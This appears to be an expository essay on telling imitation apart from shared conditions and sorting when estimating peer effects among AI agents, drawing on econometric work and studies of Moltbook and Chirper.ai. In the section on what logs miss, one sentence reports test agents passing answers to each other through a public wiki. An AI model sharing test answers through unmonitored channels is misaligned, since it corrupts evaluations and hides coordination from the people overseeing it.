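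Angrist's criticism doesn't rule out peer effects in general, and some later work has tried to measure how much bias these mechanisms cause. Feld and Zölitz (2017), in *Understanding peer effects*, studied students in higher education who were randomly assigned to teaching sections. Students gained on average from having better peers, though low achievers did worse with high-achieving peers. The paper also found that measuring ability with error can lead to a large overestimate of peer effects when groups are formed systematically, but biases the estimate towards zero when they are formed at random. In a 2014 version of the paper, Feld and Zölitz used a placebo analysis to measure the bias from the mechanisms Angrist described, and found that it was small in their setting.

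The grouping of the coding agents matters if the log records each agent's workload inaccurately and the operator sends heavy workloads to the same repositories. The average recorded workload of an agent's nine peers is then a good indicator of the agent's own true workload, because the errors largely cancel in the average. The regression will therefore attribute to the peers part of what the agent's own tests caused. Under random assignment, the peers' workload does not indicate the agent's own.

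### Agents that take turns

Manski's basic model assumes that everyone's behaviour is determined simultaneously, and that each person responds to an average that includes everyone's responses. But AI agents often act in a recorded order. An agent that wrote at ten o'clock can't have copied one that first wrote at eleven, so an analyst can relate each agent's action to what its peers had done before it.

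This can distinguish explanations that look the same once the agents' behaviour has settled. Suppose that, in the repository with an average of six database tests, agents start by adding no pauses and then respond each day to the average number their peers added the day before.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (b = 0.5, c = 0) | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 | 12 |
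| Response to peers' workload only (b = 0, c = 1) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Most of the information about imitation comes from the first few days. After that, yesterday's average equals today's, and the reflection problem applies again. Manski accepts that a model with a time lag can identify influence before behaviour has settled, but only if influence follows the assumed lag. Studies of people have assumed delays ranging from none to a whole generation, typically without evidence for their choice.

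Agent logs can supply that evidence if they record when a file or message entered each agent's context. The time an agent saved its work is a poorer guide, because agents running in parallel may each decide to pause before they have read the others' changes, yet save their own changes an hour apart.

Even with a perfect record of exposure, shared conditions that last can look like imitation. If the database slows down over four days, causing 0, 3, 4.5 and then 5.25 extra pauses per agent, the averages will be 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 without any copying. Or suppose an analyst compares many large repositories that have the same average workload, and on average 80% of any unusual slowness persists from one day to the next. Regressing today's average on yesterday's will give a coefficient of 0.8, even though b is zero. Subtracting each repository's usual level would correct for a database that is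 always slow, but not for one that is slow this week.

### What a curve can add

The reflection problem is severe in the linear model because ȳ is a straight-line function of x̄. If the relation were curved, ȳ would no longer change in fixed proportion to x̄, and an analyst might be able to separate their effects. Choices between two options produce such a curve because the share of agents choosing either option can't go below 0% or above 100%.

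The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf built the standard model of this kind in 2001. Each person chooses yes or no, and the probability of yes depends on the person's own circumstances and on the share of others expected to choose yes, weighted by an interaction effect J. Suppose all agents in a repository have the same workload, scored 0, 1 or 2, that m is the share of agents that add the pause, and that

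log odds of adding the pause = x − 1 + 2m

so that J = 2. The log odds are the logarithm of the share that add the pause divided by the share that don't. In a large repository, m has to equal the probability that the formula produces, and solving for it gives:

| Workload score | Share adding the pause | Log odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 | |
| 1 | 84% | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 95% | 2.90 | 1.21 |

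If the agents did not imitate each other and responded linearly to workload, each step would raise the log odds by the same amount. The smaller second increase is a sign of imitation, because m has less room to rise as it approaches 100%.

That inference depends on assumptions that were unnecessary in the linear model. The conversion from log odds to probabilities must be correct, because a different curve could make the steps equal. The effect of the peers' traits must be linear. If the database slows down sharply under a moderate load and only slightly more under a heavy one, the steps will shrink without any copying. Hidden conditions must be absent or take a known form. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, notes that Brock and Durlauf assume that the contextual effect is a linear function of observed variables.

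The model also assumes that agents respond to what they expect others to do, and that these expectations are right on average. This fits pupils taking a test at the same time, or people following a general norm, but it fits coding agents less well because they read specific files that specific peers have already written.

When interaction is stronger, the same group can settle at more than one average. With J = 6 and log odds of 6m − 3, the share of agents adding the pause can settle at 7% or at 93%. (A share of 50% also solves the equation, but a small disturbance would push the group away from it.) Two repositories with the same agents and tasks could then end up with opposite habits. Manski observes that this can help identification, since group averages no longer follow from traits alone. But Glaeser and Scheinkman (2000), in *Non-Market Interactions*, conclude that data can't distinguish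 models with several possible outcomes from models with large social multipliers. An unrecorded difference between the two databases could also explain the gap.

The curve also depends on which peers matter. Tchuente (2026) points out in *Who Matters to Whom?* that using the mean is an assumption about behaviour, because people might follow the best, worst or median peer instead. Three peers that add 0, 0 and 9 pauses have the same average as three that add 3 each, but an agent that follows the most extreme example will react very differently to the two groups. Tchuente's framework lets the analyst estimate how far influence leans towards the highest or lowest peers within a chosen family of rules, but an agent that opens only the first file in a search result may not follow any rule in that family.

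Volpe takes a different approach to hidden conditions and puts no restriction on them. Suppose agents built on two models, P and Q, work in the same repository. In simplified form, their tendencies to add the pause are

P: h_P + J_PP m_P + J_PQ m_Q + s

Q: h_Q + J_QP m_P + J_QQ m_Q + s

where J_PQ is how strongly P agents respond to Q agents, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Subtracting the second line from the first removes s, whatever it is. What remains depends on differences such as J_PP − J_QP, which is how much more strongly P agents follow other P agents than Q agents do.

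With this method, Volpe found that boys and girls in Tennessee primary schools conformed more to classmates of their own gender, and that Kenyan pupils deciding whether to take deworming treatment conformed more to pupils like themselves. A small class's average is a noisy measure of what its pupils expected, so Volpe also split each group at random and used one half's average as an instrument for the other's. This deals with the noise but not with a shared cause, such as a slow database used by a group of AI agents, which would affect both halves.

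The subtraction works only if s has the same effect on both types of agent, and one model may well be more likely than another to pause when a database is slow. The subtraction also removes any imitation the two types have in common. If P and Q agents all copy one another equally strongly, the four J terms are equal and their differences are zero, just as they would be if no agent copied another. The method can't be used on ten copies of one model with the same prompt and role, because there is no second type to compare.

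## Can agents that choose similar company be mistaken for imitators?

The ten coding agents couldn't choose whom they worked with, but an agent on a social platform chooses which accounts to follow and which forums to post in. Its peers may therefore resemble it before it has read anything they wrote. If the analyst can't see the trait that brings them together, their similarity can look like imitation, even if the record of who acted first is perfect.

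Suppose a platform hosts two equally common types of agent. Type A uses a certain stock phrase in 90% of its posts and type B in 10%. Each agent follows one other agent, always of its own type, and nobody copies anybody. An analyst who can't see the types compares a post by each followed agent with a later post by its follower. If the followed agent used the phrase, there is a 90% chance that it belongs to type A, and its follower then does too. The follower therefore uses the phrase with probability

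0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

If the followed agent did not use the phrase, the probability is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

The gap is 64 percentage points, and none of it comes from influence.

Comparing only followers that behaved alike in their previous post does not remove the gap, because a single post is an imperfect guide to an agent's type. Among followers whose previous post contained the phrase, 89% use it again if the followed agent used it and 50% if it did not, a gap of 39 points.

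### Why a hidden trait prevents identification

Shalizi and Thomas prove that this difficulty is general. They use a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For an agent i that may follow an agent j, the arrows are:

- Xᵢ → Yᵢ(t) and Xⱼ → Yⱼ(t − 1): each agent's hidden trait X affects its behaviour Y.
- Xᵢ → Aᵢⱼ ← Xⱼ: both traits affect A, which records whether i follows j.
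- Yᵢ(t − 1) → Yᵢ(t): an agent's past behaviour affects its present behaviour.
- Yⱼ(t − 1) → Yᵢ(t): j's earlier behaviour influences i, which can happen only if i follows j.

The analyst wants to measure the last arrow. But even without it, a path connects the two agents' behaviour:

Yⱼ(t − 1) ← Xⱼ → Aᵢⱼ ← Xᵢ → Yᵢ(t)

What j wrote earlier is evidence about j's type. If i follows j, then j's type is also evidence about i's type, which affects what i writes. The two types are related only because the analyst looks at connected pairs, and they would be unrelated in agents picked at random. Whether i follows j depends on both types, which makes it a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Selecting cases by a collider creates an association between its causes, and every study of friends or followers selects cases this way.

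The two agents' behaviour will therefore be associated whether or not one influences the other, and different amounts of influence can fit the same data. Shalizi and Thomas show that several obvious fixes fail. Controlling for the follower's past behaviour leaves the path open, and so does controlling for recorded traits that only partly capture X. Adding a third agent, letting traits and ties change over time, or assuming that all the relations are linear doesn't help either. The bias will be small, however, if the trait barely affects who follows whom.

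### Two ways out

According to Shalizi and Thomas, the problem goes away if the recorded variables capture either everything through which the trait affects behaviour or everything through which it affects contact. In the example, recording the agents' types would meet both conditions. Among type A agents alone, followers use the phrase 90% of the time, whatever the agent they follow wrote.

It is easier to observe what drives behaviour in AI agents than in people. An operator can run an agent alone on the same task and measure how often it uses the phrase. This habit rate captures the hidden trait's effect on the agent's use of the phrase, so the operator can compare agents that have the same rate but follow different accounts.

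It is easiest to observe what drives contact when a scheduler assigns peers by a known rule. If the scheduler groups agents only by role, then among agents with the same role, an agent's group is unrelated to its hidden traits. If it assigns peers at random, no trait affects contact. When agents choose their own contacts, the operator would need to know everything that went into the choice, including the model, the prompt and the accounts the agent could choose from. Software can log all of this, but if every agent has a unique prompt, there may be no two agents similar enough to compare. Researchers outside the company usually see only posts and follows.

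Shalizi and Thomas also sketch a test that doesn't require measuring the trait. The analyst splits the population in half at random, predicts one half's behaviour from the other half's past behaviour without using the network, and averages the results over many splits. Because the split ignores who follows whom, it avoids selecting on the collider. They warn that the test may have very little power to detect influence. A model update that reached all the agents over several days could produce a false positive.

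### The argument from one-way ties

One well-known attempt to separate influence from other explanations used the direction of friendship. Christakis and Fowler (2011) describe in *Social Contagion Theory* how they used the Framingham Heart Study, a medical study in Massachusetts, to reconstruct a network of 12,067 people over 32 years. The study's staff had asked participants to name a close friend who would know where to find them, and the friend often named somebody else.

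In 2007, Christakis and Fowler reported that a person's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher if a friend they had named became obese. The increase was 171% if the two had named each other, and only 13%, not distinguishable from zero, if only the friend had named the person. They argued that a shared cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both friends equally, whoever had named whom. Influence could be stronger in one direction, because people may care more about those they consider friends. To account for people choosing friends like themselves, they controlled for whether the friend had been obese at the previous examination.

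Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, objected that the figures were too imprecise to show a difference between them. The 95% interval for the 57% ran from 6% to 123%, and the interval for the 13% apparently ran from −28% to 68%, so each estimate lies inside the other's interval. Christakis and Fowler had treated the 13% as zero, although the data showed only that it could be zero.

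Lyons also doubted that the control for earlier obesity dealt with sorting. Its coefficient and the one on the friend's current obesity had opposite signs and roughly cancelled out. If the earlier measure captured people's tendency to choose similar friends, the signs should not have been opposite. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) uses an invented case to explain why one earlier measurement may not be enough. Two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because injuries have forced both to give up running. Pat gains weight within months and Lee somewhat later. Their earlier weights contain no sign of the injuries, so Lee seems to be imitating Pat.

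The most important objection is that sorting alone can make mutual ties differ from one-way ties. For example, three agents might sit at positions 0, 3 and 4 on a scale of style, each following the agent nearest to it. The agent at 0 would follow the one at 3, while the agents at 3 and 4 would follow each other. The mutual tie would span a distance of 1 and the one-way tie a distance of 3, so the mutual followers would write more alike even though no agent had influenced another.

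Shalizi and Thomas used a simulation to show that estimated influence can also differ between the two directions of a one-way tie, even when neither person influences the other. They gave each of 400 simulated people a hidden trait and made similar people more likely to be acquainted. Each person then named one acquaintance as a friend, with a preference for those near the middle of the trait's range. Only this trait affected behaviour, and its effect was nonlinear. The estimated effect of the named friend on the namer was larger than the estimate in the other direction in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected without bias.

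Christakis and Fowler replied to their critics that all methods have limits and that observational evidence can still be informative if researchers state their assumptions. They pointed to experiments and to a survey of American schoolchildren that found effects on obesity of similar size. The experiments are a good answer for the behaviours they cover, but the survey is a weaker one because schoolchildren also choose their friends, so the same bias could appear again.

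Other critics, Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher, had used the schoolchildren's data to look for the spread of acne and headaches, which are unlikely to pass between friends. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* reports that the apparent influence shrank towards zero once they accounted for differences between schools. The same paper says that none of the critiques convinced the whole field. Lyons writes that, in reply, Christakis and Fowler called the results for these conditions statistically insignificant and used a simulation to support their method.

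Ogburn recommends sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain the whole association. For two equally common types with an average usage rate of 50%, the gap that sorting alone creates is

gap = d²(2q − 1)

where d is the difference between the types' habit rates and q is the share of follows that stay within a type. Suppose an analyst observes a gap of 16 points. If agents follow only their own type, the habit rates would have to differ by 40 points to explain it, for example 70% and 30%. If a quarter of follows cross between types, they would have to differ by about 57 points. With people, the analyst can only judge whether such a trait is plausible. With AI agents, isolated runs can show whether the habit rates differ by that much.

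### Matching similar agents

Another approach is to compare agents whose recorded characteristics are similar. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a 2009 study of this kind, in which Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan examined how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger. They used 46 characteristics to estimate each user's propensity score, the probability that the user would have a friend who had adopted the service. They paired users who had such a friend with users who had similar scores but no such friend. The difference in later adoption within these pairs was their estimate of influence.

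Matching removes the effect of sorting on recorded characteristics. If people also become friends because of something unrecorded that makes them likely to adopt the service, the effect of that unrecorded factor remains in the estimate. In the stock phrase example, suppose the record contains a label, such as a self-description, that usually matches an agent's type, and the analyst compares only agents with the same label.

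| How often the label matches the type | Remaining gap, with no influence |
|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 64 points |
| 80% | 53 points |
| 95% | 25 points |
| 99% | 7 points |
| 100% | 0 points |

Matching on a label that is right four times out of five removes only a sixth of the false effect, because the followed agent's behaviour still helps predict the follower's type. Adding more characteristics helps only if they contain new information about the trait. When hidden traits make connected agents more alike, as they do here, a matched estimate is too high and is only a rough upper limit on influence. It may not be even that if the analyst matches on characteristics that peers have already changed, because this also removes some of the real influence.

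### Sorting on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post in topical forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote on them, much as people do on Reddit. Humans are meant only to watch. The site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that only 15,083 accounts visibly posted or commented in the first twelve days. Half of the accounts were active for less than two and a half minutes, and 88.3% of those that posted used only one submolt. The site did little or nothing to check whether an agent or a person was behind an account.

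Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied whether Moltbook's forums developed distinct ways of writing, and whether agents adapted to their forum or gathered where they already fitted in. Their archive covers 100 days up to 6 May 2026 and contains 3.1 million posts by about 179,000 agents. They analysed 42 forums that had enough agents, posts and comments, excluding the catch-all general forum. These forums contained 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents.

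The study converted each post into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the posts in each forum were each week. Similarity rose in 23 forums, with a statistically significant rise in 12, and fell significantly in eight, including the large forum for introductions. Average similarity within forums rose slightly, while posts drawn from all the forums together became less alike. The forums' vocabularies also diverged, with the average difference between pairs of forums rising from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

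Li and colleagues then looked for the cause. If agents were adapting, those that stayed longest should have grown more alike. The researchers studied the 31 forums that had enough agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. In most of these forums, similarity among these long-standing members was flat or falling. None of the forums that converged overall showed a significant rise in this similarity.

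Newcomers, by contrast, already resembled the forum they joined. Across 21,849 pairings of a newcomer with a forum, the first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum's typical content, compared with 0.34 for another forum picked at random. Similarity was higher for the forum they joined in 41 of the 42 forums. Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's typical content also stayed longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40) and posted more often. Li and colleagues conclude that forums became distinctive mainly by attracting and keeping compatible agents.

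But a newcomer may have read the forum before its first post. Li and colleagues say that an agent writes each post from the current thread and its system prompt, which is its operator's standing instructions. If reading the thread moved the agent towards the forum's style, its first post would already contain imitation, and the similarity of 0.47 would reflect both sorting and copying.

The flat trend among long-standing members does not rule out copying. Li and colleagues believe that the agents have no long-term memory of their own experiences, so what an agent reads one week need not affect what it writes the next. Suppose an agent always takes half of its style from its prompt and half from the current thread. It will copy as much in its hundredth post as in its first, and in a stable forum its style will show no trend. The analysis can detect gradual adaptation, such as that of a person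 who spends months in a new community, but not copying that starts afresh with every post.

Subject matter probably explains much of the newcomers' similarity as well. An agent that posts in the cybersecurity forum will tend to write about cybersecurity, so its posts will resemble that forum's content more than the music forum's. Li and colleagues tested this using the public descriptions on agents' profiles, which explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity. A difference of 0.10 remained even among 1,237 agents with generic descriptions. But they did not have the agents' system prompts, which may be far more specific than the profiles. An agent with no particular interests can also write on topic in response to the forum's name, which is a shared condition rather than sorting or copying.

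It is also unclear whether newcomers could have made the forums more uniform. They would have to resemble the forum more closely than its existing members did, and comparing it with other forums can't show that. Forums with a larger share of newcomers converged less. Li and colleagues suggest that a stable core of members helps a forum develop its own language, which doesn't fit well with the idea that newcomers drive the process.

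The evidence on retention is weak too. The difference in length of stay is only about two days, and prolific agents may look typical partly because their own posts shape the forum's average. Li and colleagues compared each post with the average of all the other posts in the forum that week, including those by the same agent. The forum on agent infrastructure had about 43 posts a week, so an agent that wrote eight of them would supply nearly a fifth of the average.

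Their study is reasonable evidence against slow adaptation on Moltbook, but it doesn't rule out rapid copying. An operator could test for rapid copying by having new agents write their first post both with and without access to the forum's threads.

### Following on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X whose users are all AI agents. Each agent starts with a short description of its character, called a backstory, and keeps some memory of its past activity. The site records when one agent follows another, so researchers can examine how similar the two were at that time.

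Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. At the time of following, agents were on average 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to accounts they did not. Hashemi and Macy take this as evidence that the similarity came before the follow. However, they measured an agent's content by the average of its posts and do not say they excluded posts made after the follow. If the average included those posts, influence after the follow could have raised the figure.

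They also found that connected agents, including those with no backstory, became about six times as similar over a year. They describe this as consistent with influence but not as proof of a cause. Interpreting the increase requires knowing how much more similar unconnected agents became over the same period. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the site replaced OpenAI's models with open-source ones around July 2023, which could have changed many agents' writing at once.

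Fadaei and colleagues studied a narrower trait in 20,080 of the site's agents. Each week, a language model scored each agent's posts from 0 (stereotypically masculine language) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. Between weeks 17 and 32, agents were slightly more likely to follow accounts with different scores, but the preference for similar accounts returned towards the end of the year. Sorting on one trait can therefore change within months, so an analyst who measures it only once may later apply the wrong correction.

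The estimate of influence related each agent's weekly change in score to the previous week's average among the accounts it followed, controlling for the agent's constant traits and any shocks common to all agents. In weeks 41 to 48, a rise of one standard deviation in that average was associated with a rise of 0.05 standard deviations in the agent's weekly change. The estimate was 0.25 when the scores of accounts two steps away in the network were used as an instrument. Outside weeks 33 to 48, no estimate using the instrument was distinguishable from zero.

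Removing constant traits helps, but it does not address a trait that makes agents change in the same direction over time, like the injuries in Ogburn's example. The instrument has a similar weakness because, if agents follow others like themselves, accounts two steps away will also tend to share the hidden trait and may react to the same events.

The sorting figures also reflect both the agents' preferences and the platform's design. At each step, Chirper.ai offers an agent a small set of actions, usually drawn from recent activity, and the agent chooses among them. Fadaei and colleagues compared new follows with all the follows that active agents could have made, though the platform may never have offered most of them. If the platform tended to offer agents accounts similar to their own, even agents with no preference would end up following others like themselves. With a log of the options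 each agent received, researchers could separate the agent's choices from the platform's. The log would also provide part of the information about contact that Shalizi and Thomas require.

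## When can the pattern of who reads whom separate the causes?

A record of who reads whom can also solve the reflection problem, provided that hidden traits did not determine those links. The problem arises when every member of a group responds to all the others, but agents often read only some of their peers, who in turn read different ones. *Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) showed that an analyst can usually use these differences to separate imitation from responses to peers' traits.

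### A chain of three agents

Suppose agent A reads B's code, B reads C's, and A never sees anything C writes. Each agent has a private task list, and x is again the number of database tests on it. If C's x increases and A adds more pauses as a result, the effect must have come through B. C's task list is therefore an instrument for B's behaviour.

The linear-in-means model shows how this works. Let each agent add one pause for every test on its own list (h = 1) and 0.4 for every pause in the code it reads (b = 0.4). Let it also add 0.2 for every test on the list of the agent it reads (c = 0.2), perhaps because it has to wait for those tests to finish. One extra test on C's list then has these effects:

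| Agent | Extra pauses | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | h |
| B | 0.6 | b × 1 + c |
| A | 0.24 | b × 0.6 |

Dividing A's response by B's gives 0.24/0.6 = 0.4, which is b. An extra test on B's list raises B's pauses by 1 and A's by 0.6. Imitation accounts for 0.4 of this 0.6 increase, so c is the remaining 0.2. Without C, the analyst would know only that b and c add up to 0.6, and could not find either one.

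With data on many chains, analysts usually do this with two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts B's pauses from C's list, and the second relates A's pauses to that prediction. Both stages control for A's and B's own lists.

The method assumes that C has no other way to influence A. Suppose A also opens one of C's files, without the log recording it, and adds 0.1 pauses for each pause it finds there. C's extra test now raises A's pauses by 0.34, and the ratio becomes 0.34/0.6 = 0.57. The estimate is more than 40% too high, and collecting more chains of the same kind would not correct it.

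A longer chain allows a partial check. If C reads a fourth agent, D, then D's task list is another instrument for B's behaviour. Without the unlogged file, this second instrument would also give an estimate of 0.4. With the file, it gives 0.65, which differs from the first instrument's 0.57, so an assumption must be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because two instruments can be wrong by similar amounts.

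### The condition for any network

Bramoullé and colleagues represent a network as a matrix, G, with one row and one column for each agent. If agent i reads n peers, row i has 1/n in each peer's column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying G by the list of traits, x, gives Gx, the average trait of each agent's peers. Multiplying by G again gives G²x, which averages the traits of the peers' own peers. Multiplying x by the identity matrix, I, gives each agent's own trait.

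The analyst can separate b and c if hb + c is not zero and the matrices I, G and G² are linearly independent. In practice, the second requirement means that no numbers λ₀ and λ₁ satisfy

G² = λ₀I + λ₁G

If such numbers existed, the average trait of an agent's peers' peers would be a fixed mixture of its own trait and its peers' average trait. Both are already in the model, so nothing would be left to serve as an instrument. In the chain, the entry for A and C is 0 in I and G but 1 in G², so no such numbers exist. The same is true of any network with at least one set of three agents i, j and k where i reads j and j reads k, but i does not read k.

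The requirement that hb + c differ from zero excludes cases where C's two effects on B cancel. If c were −0.4, C's extra test would raise B's pauses by 0.4 through imitation and lower them by 0.4 through workload. B's behaviour would not change, so A would have nothing to respond to.

If ten agents all read the whole of a shared forum, their network is complete, with a link from every agent to every other. An average over an agent's peers' peers then puts one ninth of the weight on the agent itself and eight ninths on its peers, so G² = (1/9)I + (8/9)G and the method fails. Adding more forums doesn't help if each also has ten members.

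Forums of different sizes would help, at least in theory. An agent's own trait affects its peers, whose behaviour then affects it in turn, and this feedback is stronger in small groups. With the values above, an extra test on an agent's list raises its own pauses by 1.29 in a pair but by only 1.04 in a group of ten. The analyst can estimate b and c from such differences, but only by assuming that agents respond to the average in the same way whether they read one peer or nine.

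### When each network has its own shock

So far, no hidden condition has affected the chain. If slow databases happen to be in repositories where C has a long task list, C's list will predict A's pauses even if A ignores B. Bramoullé and colleagues allow each network to have one unrecorded shock that affects all its members equally, and they remove it by subtraction. In the chain where C reads D, subtracting B's equation from A's gives

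y_A − y_B = h(x_A − x_B) + b(y_B − y_C) + c(x_B − x_C) + e_A − e_B

The shock is gone, but y_B − y_C now needs an instrument. The difference x_B − x_C can't be the instrument because it already appears in the equation. The next difference along the chain, x_C − x_D, can be used instead, so the analyst needs an agent three steps from A.

For networks in general, I, G, G² and G³ must be linearly independent, again assuming that hb + c is not zero and that every agent reads at least one other. They are independent whenever the shortest chain between some pair of agents has three or more links. If agents interact only in closed groups, the groups must have at least three different sizes.

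A star-shaped network, such as one where a coordinating agent exchanges messages with every worker and the workers never read each other, fails this stronger test. Two workers are two links apart, which is enough if there is no shared shock, but no two agents are three links apart. Here G³ = G, so the analyst can't separate b from c.

Subtraction also doesn't remove any shock that affects only part of the network, such as a slow server that A and C share while B runs on a fast one.

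### Weak identification

These conditions guarantee only that b could be recovered from unlimited data. Estimates from real datasets can be very imprecise. Bramoullé and colleagues applied their method to 55,208 pupils at American secondary schools, who had each named up to ten friends. They estimated that a one-point rise in friends' average score on a five-point index of club membership raised a pupil's own score by 0.47 points, with a standard error of 0.26. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.03 to 0.97.

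They also simulated a school of 240 pupils with randomly placed friendships and a true effect of 0.47:

| Average number of friends | Average standard error of the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.23 |
| 24 | 0.41 |
| 48 | 1.10 |
| 120 | 23.8 |

The estimate is useless when each pupil has 48 friends, a fifth of the school, because averages over so many peers hardly differ from one pupil to the next. If traits are independent, the average of 25 of them has only a fifth of the standard deviation of a single trait. In a dense network, most of an agent's peers' peers are also its own peers.

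A few links between closed groups can make the estimate much more precise. In another simulation, pupils started in separate groups of three, and the researchers redirected some of the links at random. The average standard error was 4.09 when they redirected 1% of links and 0.03 when they redirected 5%.

Wang and Jadbabaie (2025), in *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation*, studied how to estimate peer influence in a single growing network, such as a social media platform. They assumed that traits are independent across people and that the typical number of contacts rises as the network grows. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression is generally biased, however large the network becomes. Two-stage least squares still approaches the right answer if the number of contacts grows more slowly than the square root of the population, but it needs more data as the network gets denser.

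One proposal is to model the sum of peers' behaviour instead of the average, because the sum still varies as long as some people have more contacts than others. However, this changes the assumption about how influence works, since an agent that reads 20 files with one pause each would have to respond twice as strongly as an agent that reads 10 such files.

The instrument also works poorly in very sparse networks. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (Canen and Chadha, 2026) shows this for networks with randomly placed links. In very sparse ones, many agents have no peers' peers, so the instrument hardly varies. It works best at intermediate densities. In one published network of alumni ties in the US Congress, at least half of the members had no ties.

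Canen and Chadha recommend a version of the Anderson–Rubin test, which remains valid when the instrument is weak. For each value of b, the analyst subtracts b times the peers' behaviour from the agent's own and checks whether the remainder is still related to the instrument. The confidence interval contains the values of b for which the test finds no such relationship. When Canen and Chadha reanalysed a study of how armed groups in the Second Congo War responded to their allies and enemies, the intervals became much wider and included zero.

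A weak instrument also magnifies the effect of an unlogged route. Suppose C is only one of ten agents that B reads. C's extra test then raises B's pauses by 0.06 and, through B, A's by 0.024. If the unlogged file still adds 0.1 to A's pauses, the estimate is 0.124/0.06 = 2.07. This is about five times the true value of 0.4, whereas the same file raised the estimate only to 0.57 when the instrument was stronger.

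### Contacts that agents choose

The method treats the network as given, so hidden traits that affect both contact and behaviour bias its estimates too. Bramoullé and colleagues give the example of popularity, which may lead pupils to befriend other popular pupils and to join more clubs.

One method, proposed in *Peer Effects and Endogenous Social Interactions* (Jochmans, 2020), ignores an agent's own choice of contacts. It deletes all of agent A's links and predicts A's contacts from the links among the other agents. If many of them connect with agent C, A probably does too, and A's hidden traits played no part in their choices. The traits of agents that are popular with others can then serve as instruments for the traits and behaviour of A's actual peers. The method requires no detailed model of how agents choose their contacts, but it fails if sharing contacts makes two agents more likely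 to connect, as would happen on a platform that recommends the contacts of an agent's contacts.

Another response is to use contacts that somebody else assigned. In *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data*, Chan, Estrada and colleagues (2026) studied high school students in Hong Kong whose teachers had assigned their seats. The students chose their own study partners, but were more likely to study with people they sat with. They used the seating network to construct instruments for the influence of study partners, and found substantial positive effects on mathematics scores.

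The method assumes that seatmates influence each other only if they become study partners. This is a strong assumption for students who share a desk. It would be just as doubtful for AI agents that a scheduler places in the same channel, since they may read every message there before choosing whom to work with.

Networks can also change in response to the event under study. *Endogenous Interference in Randomized Experiments* (Gao, 2024) considers experiments in which a treatment leads people to form or drop ties. The network from before the treatment is then an inaccurate record of who influenced whom, and the new network partly depends on the treatment and people's hidden traits. Gao's instrument combines the earlier ties with the random treatment, for example by using the share of a person's pre-treatment friends who were treated. Like the other network instruments, it becomes weak when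 the network is dense.

Gao applied this to an experiment that offered savings accounts to women in 19 Nepalese villages. Some estimates differed in sign or statistical significance from those of ordinary regression. However, Gao's estimates measure how people respond to their friends being offered an account rather than to what their friends do, so they don't isolate imitation. An operator who gives some agents a new tool could face the same difficulty if other agents start reading those agents' files more often.

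### What logs can miss

Logs of messages and file accesses can give a much better network for AI agents than a survey gives for pupils, but only if they record what entered each agent's context. Permission to open a file is a poor substitute for a record that the agent read it. Suppose the network links A to B because A has permission to open B's file, but A opens it on only half of the occasions. C's extra test then raises A's pauses by 0.12 on average, and the ratio is 0.2. This ratio is a fair estimate of the effect of having access, but only half the effect of reading the file.

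Hidden shared storage causes the opposite error because it gives C another route to A. For example, OpenAI's test agents were passing answers through a public wiki, which a log of direct messages would not have shown. C can also influence A through shared caches, memory files, or a database that C's tests slow down for everyone.

Few agents read everything in a public forum, so the network of who reads whom may be incomplete. A record of the pages each agent loaded may contain the gaps that the method requires. But if agents search for pages that suit their tasks or habits, they are choosing whom they read, and the gaps depend on their traits.

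Even a complete record of who reads whom doesn't show how much each peer influences an agent. Tchuente argues that instruments have to follow the actual pattern of influence. Suppose A reads B, whose traits predict nine pauses, and D, whose traits predict one. If A follows their average, B and D have equal influence. If A follows the square root of their average squared count, which favours high values, B has 90% of the influence at those predicted values and D has 10%. The instrument should then give the traits of B's peers nine times as much weight as those of D's peers. Tchuente calculates these weights from predicted behaviour because using actual behaviour would bring back the reflection problem.

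### Private traits of AI agents

An operator can give an agent a trait that no other agent sees, such as a private brief, a tool or a particular model version. The best trait for separating the causes changes the behaviour of interest and little else. A line in C's brief about handling failing database tests comes close to this. A different model version would change nearly everything C writes, and B might respond in many ways that also affect A. Dividing A's response by the change in B's pauses would then attribute to the pauses effects that other parts of B's code produced.

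Quotation creates a similar problem. If B pastes C's explanation of the pause into its own code, A can respond to C's words without ever opening C's files. This can happen even in a strict pipeline, where each agent receives only the previous agent's output. The analyst would have to search B's output for text from C.

Traits must also differ between agents, because identical agents provide no instrument, whatever the shape of their network. Even when traits differ, if agents with similar briefs share a server, their briefs may predict behaviour for reasons unrelated to reading.

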